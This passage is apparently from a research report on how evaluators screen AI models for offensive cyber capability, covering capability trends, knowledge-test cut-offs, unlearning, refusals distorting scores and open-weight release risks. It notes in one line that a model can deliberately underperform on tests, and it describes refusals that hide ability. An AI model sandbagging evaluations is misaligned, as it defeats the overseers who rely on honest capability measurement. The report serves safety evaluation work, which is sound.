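| 4.7 months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

The last row is hypothetical and covers the possibility that the recent jump continues. If the doubling time were four months, a developer that tests every six months, the longest interval Microsoft allows itself, could find that its newest model handles tasks 2.8 times as long as those the last tested model could handle.

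The alert level therefore has to be well below the capability threshold. If the threshold corresponds to tasks of *H* hours and preparations take *r* months, the alert should be no higher than:

> *H* / 2^((*m* + *r*)/*d*)

If the threshold is 20 hours, roughly the length of The Last Ones, the length of task models can complete doubles every four months, and preparation takes three months, then the alert has to be set at 4.2 hours with tests every six months but can be set at 10 hours with monthly tests. Frequent testing reduces false alarms as well as delays, because the evaluator can wait until models are closer to the threshold.

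The margin is only as accurate as the estimate of *d*. In November 2025, an evaluator using AISI's figure of eight months would have set the alert at 9.2 hours, expecting nine months' warning. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, the evaluator would have had only 5.3 months, and a model could have crossed the threshold before the next test. Using the shortest plausible doubling time is safer, though it causes more false alarms.

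The formula also assumes that the evaluator has measured each model at its best. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training cyber models, shows that a model's measured score can be far below its best. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks involving vulnerabilities in real open-source software, further training raised a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from 9.75% to 51.29%, well above the 29.07% that a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters scored without such training. Anyone can train an open-weight model further at any time, without a new release that would prompt evaluators to test it again. The gain varies a lot, however, and a third Qwen model rose only from 54.51% to 63.24%.

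None of this arithmetic carries over directly to question scores. Unlike a task length, a score of 79% can't double, because the maximum is 100%. To set a margin in percentage points, an evaluator would need to know which score corresponds to the capability threshold, and no one has established that.

### Why a threshold crossing can go unnoticed

Bova and colleagues model how long testing lags behind the true level of danger. They place danger on a single scale, *y*, and assume that each test can detect it only at one level. Evaluators take the highest level at which any test has detected danger as their estimate, *ŷ*. In the model, tests can miss a danger but can't raise a false alarm, so the estimate is never above the true level, *y*ₜ. The important quantity is *r*(*u*), the detection rate, which describes how well the tests cover level *u*. The probability that the estimate is no higher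 than *ŷ* is the probability that every test between there and the true level has failed to detect anything:

> F(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrated from *ŷ* to *y*ₜ

If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the estimate ends up about 1/*k* below the truth on average. Bova and colleagues compare weak and strong testing on a scale from 0 to 10, with the danger threshold at 5 and models advancing by one level per time step. Detection rates of 0.5 and 2 reproduce their results:

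| Coverage of the scale | Weak testing: crossings never detected | Strong testing: crossings never detected |
|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 10 | 8% | Almost none |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | About 40% | About 10% |
| Danger threshold lies above the drop in coverage | More than 80% | More than 80% |

With even coverage, detection comes 1.5 steps late on average under weak testing and 0.5 steps late under strong testing. In the last row, the quality of the lower-level tests makes no difference, because those tests give no information about higher levels.

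A set of security questions resembles very good coverage of the bottom of the danger scale. Breaking into a hardened network is far higher on that scale, so adding thousands of questions of the same difficulty wouldn't help anyone notice sooner that an AI can do it. This is only an analogy. Bova and colleagues consider it too hard at present to work out detection rates for real tests, and their model doesn't include false alarms or the use of trends at one level of danger to predict a higher one. The model gives strong support for testing across the whole scale, but it can't establish how much warning a precursor gives.

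They advise dividing the budget between tests near the current level of ability and much harder ones. An evaluator with only the easier tests falls further behind, while one with only a test at the danger threshold sees repeated failures, as with Sol on Zero Energy, and may conclude that the danger is distant. Starting late also costs more, since the evaluator has less time to build the tests and knows less about which level to aim at.

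### Building a better precursor

Some of the abruptness comes from scoring only complete attacks. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, that each succeeds independently with probability *p*, and that one failure ends the attack. The whole attack then succeeds with probability *p*^32:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
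| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real agents can retry a step or find another route, so these figures understate how well any particular model would do. But they show how steady progress on single steps can look like a sudden leap on the full attack.

Irregular's results before and after Zero Energy's sudden change fit this explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on short challenges that simulate parts of a network attack, Sol already succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the figures were 85% and 100%. An evaluator tracking these scores would have known by July that models had most of the component skills. But on avoiding detection, the figures were only 51% and 52%, so a similar jump against alert defenders may be further off.

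Scores for single steps are also hard to tell apart near 100%. The rise from 95% to 99% matters most for the full attack, but 100 attempts by each model wouldn't reliably distinguish the two rates. Evaluators would need several hundred attempts per model, or harder versions of each step.

Partial credit on a long attack avoids some of this. AISI records how many of the 32 steps each model completes on The Last Ones, so it can see progress before any model finishes. ExploitBench also gives credit in stages, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the first Claude model to get beyond triggering a flaw. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is enough time for an evaluator to build a new range, at least if the staged test already exists when the first model makes progress.

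A precursor also needs items that the best models still fail. Irregular sorts its FrontierCyber challenges, which involve current, widely used systems, into four bands of difficulty and adjusts its difficulty estimates after seeing how far models get. Models still had low success rates on these challenges when Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* came out, but benchmarks rarely stay this hard for long. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so it has some interest in making this claim, but AISI has had a similar experience with its own suite.

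The test set-up also has to stay the same, or the date of the alert becomes arbitrary. Anthropic reported 60% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Sanz-Gómez and colleagues measured 46% with different agent software and 35 of the challenges. An alert set at 50% would have gone off only in Anthropic's test. To keep its set-up the same, AISI limits each task in its suite to 2.5 million tokens, although it knows that the limit understates what models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges.

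Testing checkpoints during training shortens the interval *m* and gives results before anyone outside the company can use the model. OpenAI got a few weeks' notice this way from its preliminary tests of Astra in August 2026. Knowledge tests are cheap enough to run on every checkpoint, but hands-on tests may be too, once they exist. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 12 runs on Zero Energy come to about $2,000. The larger obstacles to hands-on testing are the five months it takes to build the tests and the need to contain the agent safely.

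### Who can still use a knowledge test

The questions give more information about weaker models. In 2024, an open model with 34 billion parameters scored 45.8% on WMDP's security questions, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Models like this one would probably all score zero on a hard cyber range, so a developer couldn't tell whether its next model was any closer to succeeding.

Knowledge tests also suit a developer new to the field with no cyber range, security staff or secure place to run an attacking agent. It can run the questions on every checkpoint from the start. If the scores approach those of models that have done well in hands-on tests, it can hire outside evaluators before it trains the next model. *Feyospace-v1* shows that a small model can gain a great deal from a little specialised training, which is a reason not to wait too long.

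Such a developer can also learn from the companies ahead of it, whose progress is an early warning for everyone else. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did as well on narrow cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the warning now comes with less notice.

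Larger developers can combine the signals and require stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. Amazon already uses security questions alongside Cybench and expert red-teaming. A rise in question scores could be enough to start work on harder hands-on tests, which are useful even if the danger is years away. Restricting access to a model or pausing its training is far more disruptive and should depend on progress in those hands-on tests. In August 2025, an alert at 75% on WMDP would have justified starting to build a range like Zero Energy. After five months of work, the range would have been ready about three months before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones.

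## When can a low score safely rule a model out?

An evaluator who excuses a model from hands-on testing relies on an argument, usually without writing it down. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this type an inability argument, because it holds that a system could not do something dangerous even without safeguards. They set out each claim with its evidence and its "defeaters", the ways in which the claim could turn out to be false. Their own template uses capture-the-flag results as evidence. With a question score instead, the argument has four premises:

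1. Dangerous attack ability requires the knowledge that the questions test.
2. The model lacks that knowledge.
3. Its low score shows that it lacks it.
4. Nothing will supply the knowledge later.

If all four claims are true, the model is below the capability threshold and will stay there. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could give each claim a probability. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each claim, and treats them as independent, can be only about 66% sure that all four are true. If any claim is false, the model may still be harmless, but the low score no longer proves it.

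### Does an attack need what the questions test?

For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks and removing unwanted knowledge, human raters read 128 of the WMDP security questions and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous. One of the 20 is about the command that changes a file's permissions, and another is about compressing files. Such questions raise the scores of harmless models, which causes false alarms but not misses.

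The more serious possibility is that a model attacks well without knowing the answers. Among Meta's four models, the one with the lowest question score solved the most Cybench challenges. A model can also get around a gap in its knowledge by finding another way to attack. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.5 captured the flag without using the intended flaw 90 times (43% of its solves), and Claude Mythos Preview did so 69 times (31%).

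Trying things out on a live system can also make up for not understanding the code. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 without the source code beat GPT-5 with it in the security company XBOW's tests of web applications. Much of WMDP tests the ability to read code. These results suggest that no particular piece of knowledge is indispensable, but they don't show that an ignorant model can attack, because all of the models except the lowest scorer in Meta's comparison are strong and probably know a great deal about security.

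An agent also doesn't need to memorise a fact it can look up. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that excluded text about dangerous biology. They then wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered well when they could read the abstract containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, which limits how much such a model adds. That is less reassuring when an agent carries out an attack by itself.

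A low score on a security knowledge test can safely rule a model out only if the model is also weak at coding and general tasks. A model that plans and programs well can make use of a security manual, while one that can't write a working script will probably get little from it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* offers some support for this. It reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, trails the strongest closed models less in basic security knowledge than in keeping a long operation on track.

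### Filtered data and removed knowledge

Developers can lower a model's security score without making it much weaker at other things. They can filter the training data or use "unlearning", which alters a finished model so that it no longer produces certain knowledge. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Yi-34B, its score on the security questions fell from 45.8% to 29.2%, close to guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%.

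A cut-off depends on how scores and attack ability are related in ordinary models, which pick up security knowledge along with everything else. Filtering and unlearning break that relationship, which undermines the screen. The altered Yi-34B scored 14 points lower on security than Zephyr-7B, a much smaller model, but about 10 points higher on MMLU.

Unlearning is also easy to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues report that most methods applied to a finished model fail within a few hundred steps of further training, and sometimes within a few dozen. One of the best, circuit breaking, failed even after training on ordinary Wikipedia text, so an attacker would not need to collect special data to undo it.

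Filtering lasts longer. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER* by also suppressing medical knowledge during the original training. At one billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one that was only filtered to match an unfiltered model.

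Neither result necessarily carries over to security. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to struggle to get good text on dangerous biology, whereas Li and colleagues collected their security text by crawling GitHub, a public code-sharing site. A developer who wants a good programming model also can't remove everything that helps it find bugs. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with reference material in the prompt.

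A developer should therefore tell evaluators whether it has filtered or removed security knowledge from a model. If it has, evaluators should not use a low question score to exempt the model from further testing. If evaluators can't find out, they can compare the model's security score with the score they would expect from its general ability. A model that matches Yi-34B's MMLU score but scores near chance on security questions should get a hands-on test with access to security documentation.

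### When a score understates what a model knows

A model can score low because it refuses questions it could answer correctly. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the questions and answers 70% of the others correctly. Counting refusals as wrong gives a score of 42%, so a 50% cut-off would rule the model out despite its 70% accuracy on the questions it answers.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, explain that AISI often calculates the percentage of correct answers both for all questions and for only those the model attempts. It also reads the transcripts of wrong answers to see what is holding the model back. But the percentage for attempted questions can mislead if the model refuses the questions it would have found hardest, or attempts very few.

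The better check is to test a version without refusal training. NIST reports that AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on closed American models for this reason when comparing those models with Kimi K3. Leaving safeguards on can make a result nearly meaningless. In one part of *ExploitGym*, the agent was stopped before its first action in 88.2% of cases and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Attackers can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so a score that includes refusals has little bearing on what attackers could do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past this.

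Badly formatted answers have the same effect. In Meta's biology and chemistry tests, Llama 4 Maverick and CWM sometimes gave an answer that the scoring program couldn't read, so Meta used another model to extract it. If one answer in ten is unreadable, a true score of 55% becomes 49.5%, just below a 50% cut-off. The method Li and colleagues used, which takes the most probable of the four letters, avoids both unreadable answers and refusals. But it doesn't let the model reason before answering, which may lower a reasoning model's score.

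Models also respond differently to prompts. Meta tried several instructions on each model and found that CWM seemed to do best on written biology and chemistry questions with no standing instructions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend optimising the prompts for each model separately and averaging about five answers per question. They tune the prompts on one set of questions and score the model on another, so that the tuning doesn't inflate the result. The score under the best prompt is the relevant one for ruling a model out, because an attacker can look for good prompts too.

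A model can also underperform on purpose, so a low score should never be the only evidence that a capable model is harmless.

### What can change after the test

The software around a model can matter more than the model itself. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) finds that, in every public benchmark it reviews, putting a model into an agent makes more difference than moving to the next generation of models. CyberScoop describes an experiment by Anthropic in which two models searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21. A group that shared information found 266 but used about four times as many tokens.

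Attackers can also try more often. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one run with Opus buys 71 with DeepSeek. If a model had a 2% chance of success on each run, and the runs were independent, 71 attempts would give it a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. The gain would be smaller against a company that noticed the first few failures and fixed the vulnerability. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at XBOW, told CyberScoop that cheap models can now overtake expensive ones in this way. Six months earlier, he said, an open-source model would get lost on a long task.

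Further training is another way to add ability later, as the small Qwen model's jump on CyberGym showed.

Evaluators should screen a model again after any substantial change, but repeating the questions is useful only if the model itself has changed. A model with a new search tool or ten times the budget will get the same question score, but a model with that score can now be more dangerous. After an improvement in agent software, evaluators need to run hands-on tests on a few models that scored just below the cut-off. If those models now do well, evaluators have to lower the cut-off and run hands-on tests on the other excused models that are now above it.

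### Where to set the cut-off

With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores 25% by guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at a success rate *f*, its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*f*. The share it knows is therefore:

> *k* = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 25%, GPT-4's score of 51.8% means that it answered about 36% of the questions from knowledge rather than by guessing. But *f* can be higher if the correct answer can be inferred from the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of 1,273. With *f* at 46%, a score of 51.8% would mean that only 11% of the questions were answered from knowledge. An evaluator can run the same test on the security questions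 by showing a model only the options and measuring how far above 25% it scores.

Harmless questions also raise the score expected from a model without dangerous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* assumes that such a model would guess on the 108 dangerous questions in the sample and get 58% of the 20 harmless ones right, for an overall score of about 30%. If it knew all 20 harmless answers and still guessed on the rest, it would score 37%.

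A cut-off below 37% would therefore flag models that have no dangerous knowledge. gpt-oss-120b scored 61.4% and solved 11 Cybench challenges, so the cut-off has to be below 61.4% if evaluators want to test models like it. A cut-off of 50% is roughly in the middle and would also have flagged GPT-4. It is 11 points below gpt-oss-120b's score, which allows for refusals, poor prompts and capable models that have less knowledge. If the security questions turned out to be as easy to guess as the biology ones, the usable range would shrink to between 46% and 61%. None of these figures comes from a model known to be above a capability threshold, so they can only help evaluators decide which models to examine more closely.

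Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. By the formula given earlier, a score of 60% on 1,987 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which agrees with the 95% margins of 2.0 to 2.2 points that Meta reports for its four models. Lowering the cut-off by 2 points would cover most of this error. With a 200-question test, the standard error would rise to 3.5 points, and the evaluator would need to lower the cut-off by about 7 points.

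#### Contamination

Anyone can download WMDP, so its questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Whether this causes a miss depends on which models it affects. Suppose two models are equally dangerous and would each score 55% without contamination. The evaluator has tested one of them hands-on and sets the cut-off 5 points below its score. Contamination adds 10 points:

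| Which model saw the questions | Tested model's score | Cut-off | New model's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55% | 50% | 55% | Flagged |
| Both | 65% | 60% | 65% | Flagged |
| Only the new model | 55% | 50% | 65% | Flagged |
| Only the tested model | 65% | 60% | 55% | Missed |

Contamination cancels out only if it raises the scores of the new model and the reference model equally. If it raises only the new model's score, the evaluator runs some unnecessary hands-on tests. The dangerous error happens when a careful developer removes the test questions from its training data, because the evaluator may then rule out a capable model by comparing its score with an inflated reference score.

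A set of new, unpublished questions can reveal whether a model's score on the old ones is inflated. At the roughly $50 per question that WMDP cost, 200 new questions would cost $10,000. The difference between a model's scores on the old and new sets would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, which is small enough to detect 10 points of inflation in most cases if the two sets are equally difficult.

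### Other screens

Security questions are not the only cheap test available, and each alternative misses different models.

| Screen | Advantage over security questions | Dangerous model it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Refusals and filtered data don't affect it | A small model with specialised training |
| General benchmarks | Cover planning, reasoning and coding | A model trained further only on attacks |
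| Comparison with a reference model | Connects the new model to earlier hands-on results | One of a long series, each slightly stronger than the last |
| Easy hands-on tasks | Cover tools, look-ups and recovery from mistakes | A specialist whose skill the tasks don't include |

Compute is the crudest of these. In the check by Pimpale and colleagues, it predicted models' benchmark scores less accurately than general ability did. It is still worth recording, because a very low score is suspicious when a model was trained with a lot of compute.

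General benchmarks appear to overstate the hacking ability of the leading open-weight models by a few months. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that these models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best of them is six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber ability. Screening these models by general ability would therefore lead to extra tests but not to misses. An open-weight model with special security training could easily be an exception.

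A reference model is useful only if evaluators have tested it hands-on. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with such models and judged that it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American ones. Comparisons become risky when each new model serves as the reference for the next. If each model may score up to 2 points more than its predecessor, the fifth successor can score 10 points more than the model that evaluators tested. The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" route has the same weakness unless developers keep comparing new models with the original reference.

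### A middle tier of easy attacks

A short set of easy hands-on tasks can identify dangerous models that a knowledge test would wrongly rule out. This follows the reasoning of Goemans and colleagues, who advise developers to start with the least sophisticated ways of causing harm, because a model that can't manage those probably can't manage the harder ones.

AISI's short tasks give an idea of what such a set could look like. Of the 70 that it uses for comparisons over time, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field. On tasks that both models could solve every time, the average cost was $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. At those rates, one pass over the 43 easier tasks would cost roughly $650 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $260 for GLM-5.2, and somewhat more if the model keeps failing until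 its budget runs out. *CyberGym* (2025) puts a full run of its much larger set at about $3,000, or $2 per task, with the models' extended reasoning turned off.

Evaluators would still have to isolate the tasks from the internet, but they wouldn't need to build a simulated company network. They should give the agent several attempts per task and a search tool or a local library of security documents. For a model with filtered training data, they should also test a version trained further on security text.

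A model that fails all 43 tasks probably couldn't solve more than about 7% of similar ones, by the formula used earlier for perfect records. But difficulty for people is only a rough guide to difficulty for models. Cybench grades its challenges by how quickly human competitors solved them, yet in Meta's test Llama 4 Maverick solved one of the hard challenges and none of the medium ones. A good set of tasks would therefore cover several skills and include a few harder ones.

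Contamination affects hands-on tasks as well. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that two models together solved 49 of 360 public challenges, but only 35 when the prompt told them not to use anything they had learned about the assignment beforehand, a drop of 29%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, or to the instruction also discouraging the use of legitimate knowledge. Contamination is still less of a problem here than in the knowledge questions. If evaluators flag any model that solves more than, say, two easy tasks, memorised solutions can only cause false alarms.

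The middle tier of easy tasks should go to models that the questions have screened out. If a model had to be flagged by both the questions and the easy tasks before it got a full test, adding the easy tasks would produce more misses. In the earlier example of 200 models, the questions caught 90% of the dangerous ones. If the easy tasks caught nine in ten of the rest, the sensitivity would rise to 99%. Testing the 134 screened-out models at $500 each would cost $67,000. If one in ten of the safe models among them also went on to a full test by mistake, the total extra cost would be about $350,000.

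### Open weights

Closed models usually reach a new level of attack ability first. In its July 2026 comparison, AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it:

| Test | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
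| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The lag was longer on the simulated network, where DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from only a few ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

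Kimi K3 then completed The Last Ones, which AISI had first seen a closed model do only three months earlier. According to NIST, it succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, which the most capable models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular also found that it was the first open-weight model to solve any of the multi-stage scenarios in one of its test suites. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore shorter for a first success than for reliable performance, and an attacker who can make repeated attempts may need only one success.

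GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model to break into Zero Energy. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one with the same ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jumps of 2026, but evaluators deciding which tests to have ready would be unwise to assume they won't.

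The other reason to treat these models differently is that their release can't be reversed. A developer can withdraw a closed model, add a filter or ban a user, but can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights. Goemans and colleagues conclude that the case for releasing such a model may need more foresight, because the developer can't take it offline if the argument fails. Re-screening the model as conditions change can still warn defenders, but the model will remain available. The test before release therefore has to allow for tools and training methods that don't exist yet.

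A miss can also do harm for longer if the model is open-weight. If a closed model is retested every six months and people use an open one for three years, the harm can last up to six times as long. In the example of 200 models, raising the loss per miss from $1 million to $6 million would make the low cut-off cheaper than the middle one. The extra harm may fade sooner, because attackers will switch to stronger open-weight models as they come out.

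For the security questions, a stricter cut-off means a lower one, perhaps 40% instead of 50%. Zephyr-7B, a small model by the standards of early 2024, scored 42.9%, so a 40% cut-off would flag most open-weight models of any size for further testing. That seems right for an irreversible decision, especially when the next test costs a few hundred dollars.

### Three hypothetical models

One company has trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model to answer customers' questions through its own website. A second has filtered security text out of the training data for a 32-billion-parameter coding model and is about to publish the weights. A third has a new frontier model. The evaluator gives the test questions to a version of each model without refusal training.

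| | Small chat model | Open-weight coding model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questions | 34% | 36% | 88% |
| Cut-off | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Coding and general ability | Weak | Strong at coding | Among the best |
| Security knowledge filtered or removed | No | Yes | No |
| Easy tasks solved (of 43) | 0 | 9, or 21 after further training | Skipped |
| Decision | Excuse for now | Full hands-on test before release | Full hands-on test |

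The chat model's score is within the range for a model with no dangerous knowledge, and its coding is so weak that a search tool is unlikely to make it capable of an attack. The easy tasks cost about $12 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price of $0.28 per task, so there is no reason to skip them. The model stays in the evaluator's pool for random audits, and the company has to report back if it retrains the model or lets it run commands.

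The coding model scores almost the same on the questions as the chat model, and even under the stricter cut-off it would have skipped the full test. Its score is low because the developer removed the relevant knowledge from the training data. The nine easy tasks show that it can carry out some attacks without that knowledge, and the jump to 21 shows how quickly someone with the weights could restore some of it. If the full test finds that the retrained version is above the capability threshold, the developer shouldn't publish the weights, however low the original model's question score.

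The evaluator could have skipped the questions for the frontier model, because it would have needed further testing whatever it scored. Comparing it with its predecessor wouldn't be enough to rule it out either, because results on AISI's Zero Energy range changed abruptly from one model to the next. If the model had scored 45% instead of 88%, the evaluator should have suspected a fault in the test and looked for refusals, unreadable answers or filtered data.

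## What does a low score prove when a developer cites it as reassurance?

Developers rarely cite a low score on security questions as proof that a model is safe. More often, they publish a high score and use other evidence to argue that the model is safe. Ten model documents from 2025 and 2026 report such scores. All ten also report results from hands-on tests, and none bases its conclusion about cyber risk on the questions alone.

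xAI published six of them: the Grok 4 card described earlier, the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which names the developer as SpaceXAI. Two concern Amazon's Nova models. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, assessed the company's most capable model of the time, and the report on Nova 2.0 Lite followed in January 2026. Meta's report covers Code World Model (CWM), and Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) covers a small model for finding and patching vulnerabilities.

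| Model | Security questions | Hands-on results | Threshold set beforehand | Conclusion about cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier (Krishna and colleagues) | Better than Nova Pro | Capture-the-flag rate unchanged from Nova Pro | In words | Within safety thresholds |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 79% | Cybench 43% | None stated | Weaker than a human professional at whole attacks |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI) | 62.1% | Cybench 22.5% | None stated | Weaker than Grok 4, so no meaningful change in risk |
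| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 81.4% | Cybench 30% | None stated | Close to Grok 4's capabilities but below them |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 84% | Cybench 39% | None stated | Similar to other frontier models, well below human experts |
| Nova 2.0 Lite (Amazon) | Above 85% on two sets | Cybench, Hack The Box | In words | Below the critical threshold |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 91% | Cybench 53% | None stated | Not beyond the current frontier, so no substantial increase in risk |
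| CWM (Meta) | 63.6% | Cybench and two other tests | In words | No added risk beyond existing models |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash (Microsoft) | 55.3% and 33% on two sets | CVE-Bench 31.4%, ExploitGym 0% | None stated | No statement about a capability threshold |
| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | 90.1% | CyberGym 79.7%, CVE-Bench 39.8% | No figure for cyber | Gains mostly in defensive tasks |

The Grok models and CWM all scored at least 62.1% on the WMDP security questions, so a 50% cut-off would have required hands-on testing for all of them.

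The five Grok models with Cybench results also add a little evidence on whether scores on knowledge questions predict performance on attack tasks. The rank correlation between the two is 0.7, and one at least that high would happen by chance about one time in nine. The same models ranked first and last on both tests, but Grok 4 beat Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 on Cybench while answering fewer questions correctly than either.

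None of the developers gives a cut-off for its question scores, though xAI once planned to set numerical thresholds. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a draft from February, has a table of benchmarks with placeholders in the threshold column, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a virology test. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, lists both the WMDP security questions and Cybench but gives no number for either. It does set numerical limits elsewhere, such as that a model may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. The June 2026 revision, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), bases the decision on an overall judgment of the evidence and gives no numerical threshold for cyber.

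This makes one statement about Grok 4.6 hard to check. In a chapter on biology and chemistry that also includes the WMDP security score, SpaceXAI concludes that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses. If the conclusion covers security, the threshold must be above the model's score of 90.1%, which hardly any model could exceed. If it covers only biology and chemistry, the security score is not evidence for it. The company's conclusion about cyber, in a separate chapter, is based on hands-on tests.

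### Claiming that the model lacks the ability

The strongest claim a developer can make is that a model can't carry out a dangerous attack or substantially help with one. Backing up that claim requires hands-on tests close to the capability threshold, with safeguards off and a serious effort to elicit the model's abilities. A low score on a knowledge test can at most add to the evidence from such tests.

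Amazon's reports show how safeguards can make test results harder to interpret. Nova Premier answered more security questions than its predecessor but solved about the same share of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Krishna and colleagues inferred that greater knowledge hadn't made the model better at attacks. But in one challenge, which involved smuggling commands into a Python program, the model had worked out the attack when content filters stopped it from writing the final exploit. The unchanged solve rate may therefore partly reflect the filters. Amazon's security teams also asked the model to write malware and find unknown flaws, and credited its "capable guardrails" for the result. That is evidence of working safeguards, not of a lack of ability. Goemans and colleagues call an argument that relies on safeguards a control argument, and it fails if attackers get past them.

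MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, but Microsoft had deliberately made the model cautious about ambiguous requests and ran the benchmarks with its safety training in place. The zeros could mean that it can't write exploits or that it declined to. The model is useful alongside others. When Microsoft used it to replace 80% of the models in its vulnerability-scanning system, the system's score on CyberGym rose from 88.4% to 95.95%. Microsoft doesn't cite the zeros as proof of safety, and it restricts the model to approved customers.

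Two Grok model cards show how much refusals can affect a score. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI reports a CyberGym score of 0% for Claude Opus 4.8 because the model refused to reproduce any vulnerabilities. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI reports 78.1% for the same model, using a result obtained without safeguards.

The question scores in these cards are uncertain for a similar reason. Both cards give Grok 4.5 the same WMDP scores of 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry. According to the earlier card, the company measured them with safeguards on, but according to the later one, tests in that chapter ran without production safeguards unless otherwise stated. The safeguards may have made no difference, or the company may have copied the old figures into the new card. The later card also shows the security score rising from 83.2% for Grok 4.5 to 90.1% for Grok 4.6. If the company tested only the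 older model with safeguards on, some of that rise could come from fewer refusals.

xAI's case for Grok 4 is better suited to its conclusion. The company removed safeguards before testing and relied on outside evaluators, who used realistic tasks in which the model had to find many exploits and chain them together. Such a result still goes out of date. In December 2025 xAI was still citing outside tests that put its models below human professionals. By June 2026, xAI was writing that frontier models in agent software could already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance, exploit development and running a campaign.

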